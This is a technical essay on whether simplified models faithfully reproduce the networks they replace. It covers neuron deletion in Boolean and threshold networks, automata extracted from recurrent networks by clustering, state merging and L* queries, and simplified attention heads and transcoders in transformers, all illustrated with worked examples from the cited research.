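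In *Negative local feedbacks in Boolean networks*, Ruet (2018) calls an asynchronous cycle attractive if each of its states has exactly one possible successor, and recounts a proof that these cycles also remain after a neuron is removed. The reduced network can have an attractive cycle even when the original has none.

Cyclic attractors may not survive the removal of a neuron intact. Under asynchronous updating, every attractor of the original network leaves at least one attractor in the reduced network, so the number of attractors can rise but cannot fall. The reduced network may still lack some of an attractor's states. Under synchronous updating, a whole cycle can vanish. For example, two neurons that copy each other, x′ = y and y′ = x, have the fixed points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the cycle (0, 1) ↔ (1, 0) when updated together. Deleting y leaves x′ = x, which has two fixed points and no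 cycle. Pastva, Park and colleagues (2024) use the same pair in *An open problem* to show how much a cycle can depend on timing. If only one of the two neurons updates, the network reaches a fixed point immediately.

Espinoza, Goles and Montalva-Medel (2025) reduced a Boolean model of drug resistance in lung cancer from 31 variables to nine, removing variables in stages and adapting the remaining rules as they went. Under synchronous updating, the full model had three cycles, and removing two variables reduced this to one. The nine-variable network kept the three steady states that matter clinically when DNA damage is present under all 10,632 representative update schedules they tested. About 31 per cent of these schedules also produced cycles.

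Espinoza and colleagues call the lost cycles spurious because the publication that introduced the model gives them no biological function. The cycles may well be artefacts of the disease model, but the 31-variable network has them, so a simplified network without them does not reproduce all of its behaviour. Espinoza and colleagues later changed the rule for one gene to remove the last cycle under synchronous updating, which may improve the disease model but takes it further from the network they started with.

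### When the attractors are safe

Schwieger and Tonello prove that deleting a neuron preserves all asynchronous attractors if two conditions hold. No chain of arrows may lead from the neuron back to itself through other neurons, and the neuron's inputs may influence the neurons downstream of it only through the neuron itself. The three-neuron network violates the second condition because u also feeds w directly, which allows w to compare the current value of u with an older one.

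Schwieger and Tonello show that deleting a relay neuron, which has one input and one output, can be unsafe even if its input and its target do not feed each other. This refutes a claim in an earlier paper. Their counterexamples are networks that contain a chain of relays. In the smallest one, u feeds v₁, v₁ feeds v₂, and v₂ feeds three neurons w₁, w₂ and w₃, which also feed one another and u.

The three w neurons have to switch on in order. Neurons w₁ and w₃ can switch on only while v₂ is on, and w₂ only while v₂ is off. Since u can switch freely only while all three w neurons are off, the network has to set v₂ on, v₁ off and u on before any of them switches on. As these values move along the chain, v₂ is on, then off, then on again, which lets the w neurons switch on in turn. The original network's only attractor is the state with every neuron on. If we delete one relay, the shorter chain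 can store only two values. The network then can't switch on w₃ from the state with everything off, so it must have another attractor. The same construction works for a chain of any length, although Schwieger and Tonello concede that such counterexamples can be quite artificial.

### Testing one state from each attractor

Every asynchronous attractor of the original network has a corresponding attractor in the reduced network, so one can find candidates in the reduced network and test them in the original. *Attractor identification in asynchronous Boolean dynamics with network reduction* (Tonello and Paulevé, 2023) takes one state from each reduced attractor and lifts it by filling in the deleted neurons with the values their rules prescribe. If the reduced attractor corresponds to an original one, the lifted state always belongs to that original attractor. Filling in other values can give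 a state outside it.

In the three-neuron example, (0, 0) lifts to (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1) lifts to (0, 0, 1). The original network can get from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) by switching u on, w on and u off. It can return by switching u on, v on, u off, w off and v off. The two lifted states therefore belong to the same attractor, which the reduction has split in two.

A reduction can also create an attractor that the original network lacks. In another example from the 2023 paper, neurons x and y share the rule "on if x or y is on and z is off", and z switches on if both x and y are on. The original always ends with everything off. To get there, z switches on and stays on while x and y switch off one after the other. Without z, the rule for both x and y becomes "on if exactly one of x and y is on". From (1, 1), either neuron can switch off, but the other then keeps itself on and switches the first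 back on. The states (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) thus form a cyclic attractor. Lifting (1, 0) gives (1, 0, 0), from which the original can reach the fixed point at zero and never return, so the candidate fails. Under synchronous updating, the cycle doesn't form, because both neurons switch off together.

Searching for such routes can take a long time, so Tonello and Paulevé first use a faster filter. Fixing some neurons and leaving the others free defines a set of states, which is called a trap space if no update can leave it. A trap space is minimal if it contains no smaller one. Each minimal trap space contains at least one attractor under any way of updating, as *Computational Complexity of Minimal Trap Spaces in Boolean Networks* (2022) notes. So if a minimal trap space of the original network contains only one candidate, that candidate must be real. Only candidates that share a minimal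 trap space or lie outside all of them require a search.

The filter settles most cases in practice. On 13 biological models with 53 to 183 variables, the program AEON found the attractors of every model in under 30 seconds after reduction. Without reduction, it failed to finish six of the models within an hour. Only one model produced candidates outside the minimal trap spaces, and no model produced two candidates in the same minimal trap space. Random networks in which each variable had two inputs gave similar results, with a total of five doubtful candidates across the networks that AEON finished.

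Pastva and colleagues looked for attractors outside every minimal trap space. They found none in about 14,000 variants of published biological models under asynchronous updating, but reducing two of the published models created some. In more than 100 million random networks, such attractors were rare when each variable had few inputs and less rare when it had many. Inserting a single relay eliminated nearly all of them in networks with few connections. Inserting a relay is the reverse of deleting v, and the result suggests that many of these attractors exist only because the network has no delay in the right place.

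### How far exhaustive checking can go

A network with n on/off neurons has 2ⁿ states. *BoolForge* (2025), which describes a software package for Boolean networks, puts the practical limit for an exhaustive analysis of attractors at about 25 variables, or 34 million states. More efficient methods can handle many larger networks, but no method is likely to be fast on every network, because deciding whether a given state belongs to an attractor is PSPACE-complete under both ways of updating.

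Drobyshev and Bokov (2026), in *A Complete Complexity Dichotomy for Cyclic Attractor Detection in Boolean Networks*, study which rules make it hard to decide whether a synchronous network has a cycle of exactly k steps, for a fixed k of at least two. The problem is NP-complete if the rules can express the majority of three inputs, and also for certain mixtures of AND and OR. It is solvable in polynomial time if all rules are ANDs, all are ORs, or all are sums modulo 2 (which include "exactly one of x and y").

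Majority makes the problem hard because one input passes through unchanged only when the other two disagree, as with w in the three-neuron network. This can act as a gate that lets a repeating signal through only when other neurons satisfy a condition, which can encode a difficult logical puzzle. Threshold neurons can compute majorities, so networks of them include these hard cases. Drobyshev and Bokov stress that their result concerns the worst case and does not imply that the problem is typically hard for networks from applications.

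Refuting one proposed cycle is much easier than ruling out all others. Suppose the reduced three-neuron network has the synchronous cycle (0, 0) ↔ (1, 0). In a real cycle, the removed neuron v must have the value that u had one step earlier. Since u was 1 in the step before (0, 0), that state must correspond to (0, 1, 0) in the original network. That network then goes to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) rather than returning to (0, 1, 0), so the cycle is spurious. But this check can only reject cycles that appear in the reduced network, so it would never find the cycle that disappeared from the pair of neurons that copy each other.

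### From genes to neurons

Most of this literature is about gene regulation, where "on" means that a gene or protein is active and attractors represent types of cell behaviour. The theorems hold for any on/off rules, so they also apply to threshold neurons. The counterexamples apply to threshold neurons only if their rules are threshold rules, as they are in the three-neuron network.

Not every gene behaves like a threshold neuron. *A Learning Algorithm for Threshold Boolean Networks with Prescribed Fixed Points* (2026) reports that an attempt to fit threshold rules to a network of 13 genes involved in flower development failed for three of them. Deleting a neuron from a threshold network can also leave a rule that no single threshold neuron can compute. In the example with x, y and z, all three original rules are threshold rules, but deletion produces the rule "exactly one of x and y", which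 is not. The reduced network is still Boolean, but it is no longer a network of threshold neurons.

The reassuring statistics from published gene network models apply less well to trained recurrent networks. Genes in those models often have four inputs or fewer, while a neuron in a trained recurrent network may receive input from every other neuron. Pastva and colleagues' results on random networks suggest that densely connected networks are more prone to unusual attractors. Trained networks also usually update synchronously, and under synchronous updating, removing a neuron can both create and eliminate cycles.

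The three-neuron example also works when activations are not exactly 0 or 1, as they rarely are in real networks. If we multiply all its weights and constants by 20 and replace the hard threshold with a sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, a network that starts at (1, 0, 0) stays within 0.001 of the same two-state cycle. The version without v still keeps w almost constant. These theorems give no guarantee for networks whose activations take many intermediate values or that receive new input at every step. A tester can still start the original network from states in which the deleted neuron lags behind its inputs, then compare its behavior with that of the simplified network.

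## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks, and their loops

Deleting a neuron from a recurrent network leaves a smaller recurrent network, whereas a finite automaton consists of states and transitions instead of neurons. Its transition function δ gives the next state for each state and input symbol. The automaton accepts a string if reading it takes the automaton from its start state to an accepting state.

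For example, an automaton needs only two states, "even" and "odd", to accept exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s. Reading a 1 moves it to the other state, and reading a 0 keeps it in the same state. These transitions form loops, so the automaton can read strings of any length.

A recurrent network that classifies strings works in a similar way. Its hidden state h is the list of its activations, a function g computes the next hidden state from h and the next symbol x, and a classifier accepts or rejects. The difference is that there may be infinitely many hidden states. An automaton is a valid model of the network if an alignment map τ assigns each hidden state to an automaton state with the same answer, and if

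τ(g(h, x)) = δ(τ(h), x)

for every symbol x and every hidden state h that the network can reach. This is the condition for causal abstraction applied to a single time step. If it holds at every step, the automaton is right about strings of every length.

Two strings can therefore share a state only if the network gives the same answer after both, whatever symbols follow. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) explains the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which states that a finite automaton can recognise a language (a set of strings) exactly when this rule sorts all strings into finitely many classes.

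For example, a network with two neurons can read strings of the symbol a and accept those with fewer than four a's. The first neuron always has the value 1, and the second, c, starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 with every a. The network accepts a string if c ends below 0.35. The smallest automaton that accepts the same strings has five states, one each for zero, one, two and three a's, and one for four or more.

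### Clustering hidden states

The oldest way to extract an automaton is to divide the network's hidden states into groups. As Marzouk describes the procedure, a researcher runs the network on many strings, records the hidden states, and groups similar ones with an algorithm such as k-means. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton. The researcher then adds transitions by checking which cluster the network enters after each symbol. Finally, minimisation merges states that no string can distinguish, which makes the automaton smaller without changing its language.

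Suppose we run the example network on up to five a's and get two clusters, one for zero to three a's and one for four and five. Reading another a after zero, one or two a's keeps the network in the first cluster, but reading one after three a's moves it to the second. The automaton can have only one transition for each cluster and symbol, and the usual solution is to choose it by majority vote. Here the vote is three to one for staying in the first cluster. This removes the only transition that enforced the limit, so the automaton never leaves its accepting state and accepts every string.

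Such a conflict violates the condition above, so the clusters are too coarse. Some methods miss it because they search outwards from the start state and don't continue from a cluster they have already visited. In the example, such a search stops after the first a, which leads back to the same cluster, so it never reaches the hidden state for three a's.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with too many states and no loops. They build a prefix tree, which has one state for every beginning of every sample string. Each state stores the network's answer and its hidden state at that point. If the sample contains only the empty string, a and aa, the tree is a chain of three accepting states,

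q₀ → q₁ → q₂,

with an a on each arrow. It rejects all longer strings, including aaa, which the network accepts.

The method merges two states if the network gives the same answer in both and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction, meaning that the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 1 − κ for a small tolerance κ. The merged state keeps the transitions of both.

With κ = 0.01, q₀ and q₁ can be merged, because their hidden states are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and the cosine is 0.995. The arrow from q₀ to q₁ then becomes a loop from the merged state to itself. Whether q₂ joins them depends on which hidden state the merged state keeps, since the cosine between q₂ and q₁ is 0.995 but that between q₂ and q₀ is only 0.981. Merrill and Tsilivis mention that the order of merging can matter in this way. If q₂ joins, the result is a single state with a loop. In both cases the automaton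 accepts any number of a's. The network also accepts aaa, so that string does not refute the automaton, but aaaa does, because the network rejects it.

A stricter tolerance of 0.001 would have prevented the merge, but would have left only the tree. An automaton without loops can accept only finitely many strings, so it needs loops to generalise beyond the sample. Minimisation can't replace merging here, because it preserves the tree's output on every string, including the strings the tree gets wrong.

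Merrill and Tsilivis tested their method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark with two symbols. One language contains only repetitions of ab, and another contains all strings without aaa. The networks had 100 recurrent neurons and classified every test string correctly. With a prefix tree built from 300 strings of length 10, the method found the correct automaton for the first six languages in every run. For the seventh, it did so in three of five runs and averaged 99.62 per cent accuracy on strings of up to 50 symbols. Clustering with k-means also succeeded on the first six but had an accuracy of 57.35 per cent on the seventh, which is close to chance.

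For repetitions of ab, a tolerance of κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states.

There is a theoretical reason why such a small tolerance works. The neurons' activations lie between −1 and 1, and large weights push them towards these extremes. If all 100 activations are exactly −1 or 1, two different hidden states have a cosine of at most 0.98, so κ = 0.01 never merges them. This guarantee does not apply to the network that accepts fewer than four a's, because c takes many intermediate values.

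### Learning by queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given string, and running the network gives the answer. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings and, if not, asks for a string on which they differ.

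L* stores the answers to membership queries in a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. Beginnings with identical rows count as the same state. At first the only ending is the empty string. The network accepts both the empty string and a, so their rows are identical. L* therefore proposes the same faulty automaton as before, one state with a loop. If the equivalence query returns aaaa, we can add its shorter endings as columns.

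| Beginning | nothing added | + a | + aa | + aaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| a | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| aa | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| aaa | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| aaaa | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| aaaaa | reject | reject | reject | reject |

The five different rows give a new automaton with five states, which is correct. Its rejecting state has a loop because the last two rows are identical.

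The hard part is answering equivalence queries. A complete procedure exists for comparing two finite automata, but *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) points out that comparison is much harder when one of the two models is more expressive than a finite automaton. Marzouk reports that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a recurrent ReLU network that assigns weights to strings is equivalent to a given weighted automaton.

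Weiss and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, treat the regions as the states of a second automaton, and explore this automaton and the proposed one in parallel. If the exploration reaches a string on which the network and the proposed automaton disagree, that string is a counterexample.

A conflict arises when two strings w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. Some ending s must distinguish those two states, so the method runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. If the automaton classifies either of these strings differently from the network, that string is a counterexample. If it classifies both the same way as the network, the region is too coarse and the method splits it. The method therefore resolves conflicts by running the original network instead of taking a majority vote. As with the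 refinement of merged feedforward networks, it checks every counterexample against the original, so L* never receives a false one.

Even if the two automata agree, the network may differ from both. The search starts with a single region containing all hidden states. In the example, the first *a* leads back to this region, so the search ends without finding a problem. Weiss and colleagues guard against this by supplying one accepted and one rejected string at the start and by making the first split very fine. In the example, the shortest rejected string is *aaaa*, which is the string needed to expose the problem.

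### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

For each of the seven Tomita languages, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton from a trained network in under two seconds. They also trained networks on random ten-state automata with three symbols. The automata they extracted agreed with these networks on about 99.9 per cent of random strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which cuts each neuron's range into equal intervals, had not finished after 1,000 seconds on the same networks and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

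A harder test used strings of letters and parentheses, in which every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one. Two networks correctly classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings, which had parentheses nested up to 11 deep. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton, and the extracted automata reached depth 8. When the researchers searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3. Nearly all random strings are unbalanced, so a network and a crude automaton both reject them, and their agreement is weak evidence that the automaton matches the network.

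For one of the two networks, the search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. In another experiment, a network trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but the search found within seconds that the network accepts 25.net and 2hs.net, which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no such string in 400 seconds.

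These strings are mistakes of the original network, not spurious counterexamples, so a valid simplified model has to reproduce them. The email automaton failed to do so. After about three minutes it had grown to 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was still close to chance. The search was useful for finding errors in the network, but it did not produce a usable model.

### Why counting defeats a finite automaton

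An automaton with k states makes k + 1 state visits while reading k symbols, counting the start state. By the pigeonhole principle, it must visit at least one state twice, and the symbols it reads between those visits take it around a loop. Repeating those symbols any number of times, or removing them, doesn't change whether the automaton accepts the string.

Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An automaton with k states that reads k a's must be in the same state after i a's and after j a's, for some i < j ≤ k. It therefore gives the same answer in both cases if i b's follow. The network accepts i a's followed by i b's but rejects j a's followed by i b's, so the automaton is wrong about one of these strings, both of which have fewer than 2k symbols. Adding states can move the first error to longer strings but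 cannot remove it.

Balanced parentheses require the same kind of counting, so each counterexample could add only one level of nesting. Merrill and Tsilivis cite earlier findings that LSTMs can learn to count, whereas simple recurrent networks and GRUs cannot. They suggest that an automaton with a counter may suit LSTMs better. On a real computer, limited precision gives every network finitely many hidden states, but usually far too many for a readable automaton.

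A network with an internal counter can still have an exact finite automaton. In the network that accepts strings with fewer than four a's, the counter c rises without limit, but once it exceeds 0.35 its value no longer affects whether the network accepts, so five states are enough.

### Telling a real loop from a spurious one

A test of a loop uses a string u that leads to it, a string v that goes round it once, and a continuation w. The tester runs the original network on u, followed by n copies of v, followed by w, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, far beyond the lengths used to build the automaton. If the loop is real, the network gives the same answer for every n. The test should include several continuations, because two hidden states can give the same answer now and different answers after further input. In the faulty automaton with one state, the loop fails at the fourth a.

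Even a very long test can miss a spurious loop. Suppose a network computes parity with two neurons, whose activations form an arrow of fixed length in the plane. The arrow starts pointing right, a 0 leaves it unchanged, and a 1 should turn it by 180 degrees. The network answers "even" if the arrow points into the right half of the plane. If the trained network turns the arrow by 179 degrees instead, the error grows by one degree with every 1.

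| Number of 1s | Error in direction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10° | correct |
| 80 | 80° | correct |
| 100 | 100° | wrong |
| 300 | 300° | correct |

The answers are wrong for strings of 91 to 269 ones and then correct again. Someone who tested only short strings and one string of 300 ones would conclude that the loop is real.

Comparing the hidden states after each pass reveals the problem much sooner. Two 1s should return the arrow to its starting point, but they leave it 2 degrees off, and each further pair adds another 2 degrees. A tester who sees this after a few passes can predict when the first wrong answer will occur without running the network that far. State merging with κ = 0.01 would still merge the two states, because the cosine of 2 degrees is 0.9994.

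*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) points out that a network which reads a drifting recurrent state can fit short inputs and fail on longer ones. But drift doesn't prove that a loop is spurious. In the five-state automaton, the loop at the rejecting state is real even though c rises with every pass, because c moves away from the threshold. If the hidden state instead returns to exactly the same values, the loop is certainly real, since the same hidden state and the same input always lead to the same result.

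Testing individual loops can miss other disagreements, so it is worth searching for them as L* does. If the network behaves exactly like some automaton with m states and the simplified model has k states, any disagreement must appear on a string of at most m + k − 2 symbols. For the network that accepts fewer than four a's and the one-state automaton, this gives 5 + 1 − 2 = 4, the length of aaaa. For a trained network, however, m is usually unknown, so checking all strings up to a certain length rules out errors only if the network's behaviour is simple enough.

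### Networks that merge states during training

In the methods above, a researcher or an algorithm decides which states to merge. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, found that training can also merge states inside the network. They trained a recurrent network with 100 neurons on the parity of all sequences of up to ten symbols. After each round of training they extracted an automaton, counting hidden states within a small distance of each other as one state.

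At first the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training sequence. The states then merged until the automaton was finite and had loops. When this happened, the network's error fell on sequences of all tested lengths at once. The network remained accurate on sequences of 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in training, which is good evidence that the loops were real.

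Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs, so if two of them require the same answers from then on, moving them together can be the fastest way to reduce the error. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible continuation. Merging required enough training data and small initial weights. Without these, the network kept its tree. It fitted the training sequences but performed at chance on sequences of 100 symbols. Even the successful network had more than the two states it needed, though minimisation reduced its automaton to two.

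They also argue that an automaton learned this way must be correct if the training data contain all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the smallest automaton for the task. This isn't true in general. It is true for parity, because the answer reveals the state, so merging states with the same answer is always safe.

Suppose the task is to accept strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is divisible by three. The smallest automaton has three states, so the training data would contain all strings of up to three symbols. A network could merge its state after bba, which has one a, with its state after aa, which has two. It would correctly reject both strings, and no training string continues past bba. But it would then accept bbaa, which has only two a's.

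### State-space models and transformers

State-space models are recurrent networks in which each symbol typically acts on the hidden state through a matrix. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) shows how to build any finite automaton into one. It assigns one neuron to each state and gives each symbol a matrix that moves the activation to the neuron for the next state. For parity, the matrix for 1 swaps two activations, so the loop never drifts. This construction shows that such networks can contain exact loops, but not that training produces them. The network that turns by 179 degrees is also a state-space model.

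Transformers don't carry a state from one symbol to the next, because they can look back at the whole string. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) still applies the method of Weiss and colleagues to them, using the activations just before the output as the state. A Moore machine is an automaton whose states can have more outputs than "accept" and "reject". Adriaensen and Maene trained small transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100.

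On parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. In two of three runs, the method returned the exact two-state parity machine in under a quarter of a second. Averaged over the three runs, the extracted machines and the transformers agreed on only about half of the last ten positions in the long strings. The loops are correct for parity, but they do not describe what the transformers do on long strings. The method did not detect this because its comparison ended before it reached strings long enough to show the difference.

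The method gave a valid model of a different faulty network. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on strings that contain only 1s, with no examples to reject. These transformers were wrong about the last ten positions of every test string. The extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly at those positions. The machines had no rejecting state, which explained the errors.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) clustered transformer activations to recover a process that moves randomly between four hidden states and emits a symbol in each. When the symbols clearly revealed the state, the recovered transition probabilities were close to the true ones, with a KL divergence of 0.114. But an untrained transformer gave 0.120, so this is not evidence that training created the states. With less revealing symbols, the trained network did better than the untrained one (0.221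 against 0.271). With the least revealing symbols, it did no better than random labels.

X also swapped activations between sequences. In the clearest case, swapping in an activation from a different cluster changed the output about 27 times as much as swapping in one from the same cluster, so the clusters mattered to the computation. But the clustering algorithm was given the correct number of states, which nobody knows in advance for a language model trained on ordinary text.

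## Simplified transformers tested on unfamiliar inputs

Adriaensen and Maene extracted automata from transformers trained on parity. The automata matched the transformers on short strings but not on long ones. Similarly, if a researcher simplifies only one part of a transformer, the simplified part may work on the inputs used to build and check it but fail on others.

### Attention, keys and queries

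A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or single characters, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes three more lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. To score an earlier token, the head multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^score, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A token that scores 2 points higher than another therefore gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight.

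In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so after ([] the next closing bracket must be round. The depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.

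The trained networks seem to work much like an algorithm that people had already written for this task. The first layer computes the depth at each position, and the second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. Friedman and colleagues simplified the head in the second layer, whose keys and queries have 32 numbers each, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They did this in three ways:

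- **Singular vectors.** They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences and found the direction along which these lists of numbers have the largest average squared size, then the largest direction at right angles to it, and so on. The simplified network keeps only the first few directions.
- **Clustering.** They grouped similar keys and similar queries, as researchers do with hidden states when they extract automata, and replaced each one with the centre of its nearest cluster.
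- **One-position attention.** They gave all the weight to the token with the highest score. This method uses no data.

### Seen and unseen structures

The structure of a sentence is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so ([]) and {()} have the same structure. Friedman and colleagues made test sets of 20,000 sentences each and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

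| Test set | Contents | Accuracy of the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | structures from the training set with different bracket types | perfect |
| Unseen structures | new structures within the training depth, in separate sets for up to 32 symbols and for more | nearly perfect |
| Greater depth | brackets nested up to 20 deep | about 75% |

With only four of the 32 directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on seen structures. On unseen structures it often disagreed with the original, which still got almost everything right. Clustering also worked better on seen structures. Both methods therefore underestimate how well the original network generalises.

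The unseen structures are less unusual than Friedman and colleagues imply by describing this as a failure out of distribution. Fifteen pairs of brackets can form almost 9.7 million structures, so a long sentence hardly ever repeats a structure from the training set. The longest sentence in the seen set has only 30 symbols. When the researchers drew new sentences from the training distribution, almost all had unseen structures, and the results closely matched those for long unseen structures. The simplified networks thus failed on ordinary new data, and a random test set would have revealed this. The seen set, on which they looked accurate, was the unusual one. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because agreement was also lower on unseen structures of up to 32 symbols.

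### Large directions and useful directions

Singular vectors rank directions by how large the keys and queries are along them, which is the same as ranking by variance if the keys and queries average to zero. The ranking does not depend on how the network uses a direction. Suppose a head represents four depths with the following keys, and uses the same numbers as queries.

| Depth | Key and query |
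|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, −1) |
| 2 | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (−3, 1) |
| 4 | (3, 1) |

The first number encodes whether the depth is odd or even, and the second separates depths 1 and 2 from depths 3 and 4. If all depths are equally common, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so the first direction accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance. Keeping only this direction looks like a good approximation.

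After the brackets ([, the current depth is 2. The original head scores the square bracket at 10 and the round one at −8, while the simplified head scores them at 9 and −9. The difference is 18 in both cases, so the attention weights are identical, as they are for every sentence that is at most two deep. After ([{, the current depth is 3. The original head scores the curly bracket at 10 and the round one at 8, which gives the curly bracket 88 per cent of the weight. The simplified head scores both at 9 and gives them equal weight. A tester who knows which direction is missing from the simplified head can choose an input like this one, where depths of the same parity compete.

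The trained networks made errors of this kind. Parity was prominent in their keys and queries, because a matching bracket is always an even number of positions from earlier occurrences of the current depth. On unseen structures of up to 32 symbols, the simplified networks usually attended to a position too early in the sentence, an even number of positions before the right one.

On the set with more deeply nested brackets, Friedman and colleagues compared the original network with a simplified version that kept eight directions. When the original made a mistake at depths up to ten, both versions tended to attend to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. Beyond depth ten their errors diverged, and at depths 11 and 12 the simplified network failed in many cases that the original got right. The simplified network could therefore help to explain the original's mistakes at depths up to ten,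 but not its behaviour at new depths.

One possible reason for the failure on deeper brackets is an unrepresentative sample. The training sentences contain no depth greater than ten, so the analysis may have discarded directions that the network uses only for deeper brackets. Clustering has the same problem because it must replace a key from depth 12 with a centre computed from shallower keys. But the sample cannot explain the failure on new sentences from the training distribution, because the directions came from sentences of the same kind. The more likely reason for that failure is that the network depends on directions in which its keys and queries vary little.

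Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that variance can be a misleading guide to what a network computes. They trained a network with 32 binary inputs to give two answers. The easy answer is a copy of one input, and the hard answer is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The network learned both perfectly, and both matter equally to the task. Yet in the layer before the output, the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance. A plot of the two directions with the greatest variance showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network computes only the easy answer.

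Training the network on the hard answer first narrowed the gap, but the easy answer still took up more variance. Lampinen and colleagues then counted the variance due to all 16 combinations of the four inputs, since a network can represent a hard feature through many intermediate steps. With this wider count, the gap disappeared if the network had learned the hard answer first, but remained large if it had learned both together. The variance a feature takes up therefore depends partly on training history. Pruning by variance relies on the same doubtful link between variance and importance.

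### A simplified network that beats the original

One-position attention matched the original well on both seen and unseen structures. At greater depths, it did slightly better than the original, especially on the deepest brackets and in cases where the original gave the right position the most weight.

Suppose the correct round bracket gets 40 per cent of the attention and three square brackets get 20 per cent each. If each value adds its attention weight to the score for its own bracket type, the original network wrongly predicts a square bracket, by 60 to 40. One-position attention puts all the weight on the round bracket and so predicts correctly. Friedman and colleagues found that spreading attention across several brackets in this way explains many of the original network's errors on deeply nested sentences.

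The improvement is an artefact. It would be useful in a replacement for the network, but anyone using the simplified model to find the depth at which the network starts making mistakes would overestimate that depth. The simplified model's success on unseen structures didn't reveal this problem, so a test on one kind of unfamiliar input can't replace a test on another. Building the simplified model without data only changed the direction of the error and didn't prevent it.

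### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. These had four layers with four heads each and were trained on Java functions with brackets up to three deep. The researchers used singular vectors to simplify one head at a time. For characters that the original model predicted correctly, they counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

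Agreement between the simplified and original networks was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, three languages the networks were not trained on. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the type of a bracket in real code is often predictable from other clues, so an error in one attention head matters less.

The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which a network can often predict from the characters just before. One head was particularly sensitive to simplification. When the researchers kept 16 of its 64 directions, agreement on repeated names fell to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in an unseen language. This head appears to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier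 occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

Agreement was even lower on characters that the original model predicted wrongly, which matters when a simplified model is used to predict errors. The gap in agreement between familiar and unfamiliar languages was generally smaller for these characters.

In another experiment, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. Simplified versions performed as well on instructions that used the verb "jump" in new combinations as on familiar instructions, possibly because the original networks had learned to represent "jump" like other verbs. They did slightly worse on longer sequences. All these networks are small. Simplifying several heads together could also cause larger errors than simplifying one.

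### Replacing layers with transcoders

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer usually contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Its neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP with many more units, called features, of which only a few are active on any token. Training adjusts it to reproduce the MLP's output while penalising active features:

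training loss = squared error of the output + λ · penalty for active features.

A larger λ produces fewer active features but a worse match. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used transcoders to analyse a circuit in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed the method further in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which uses cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with these features gives a replacement model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

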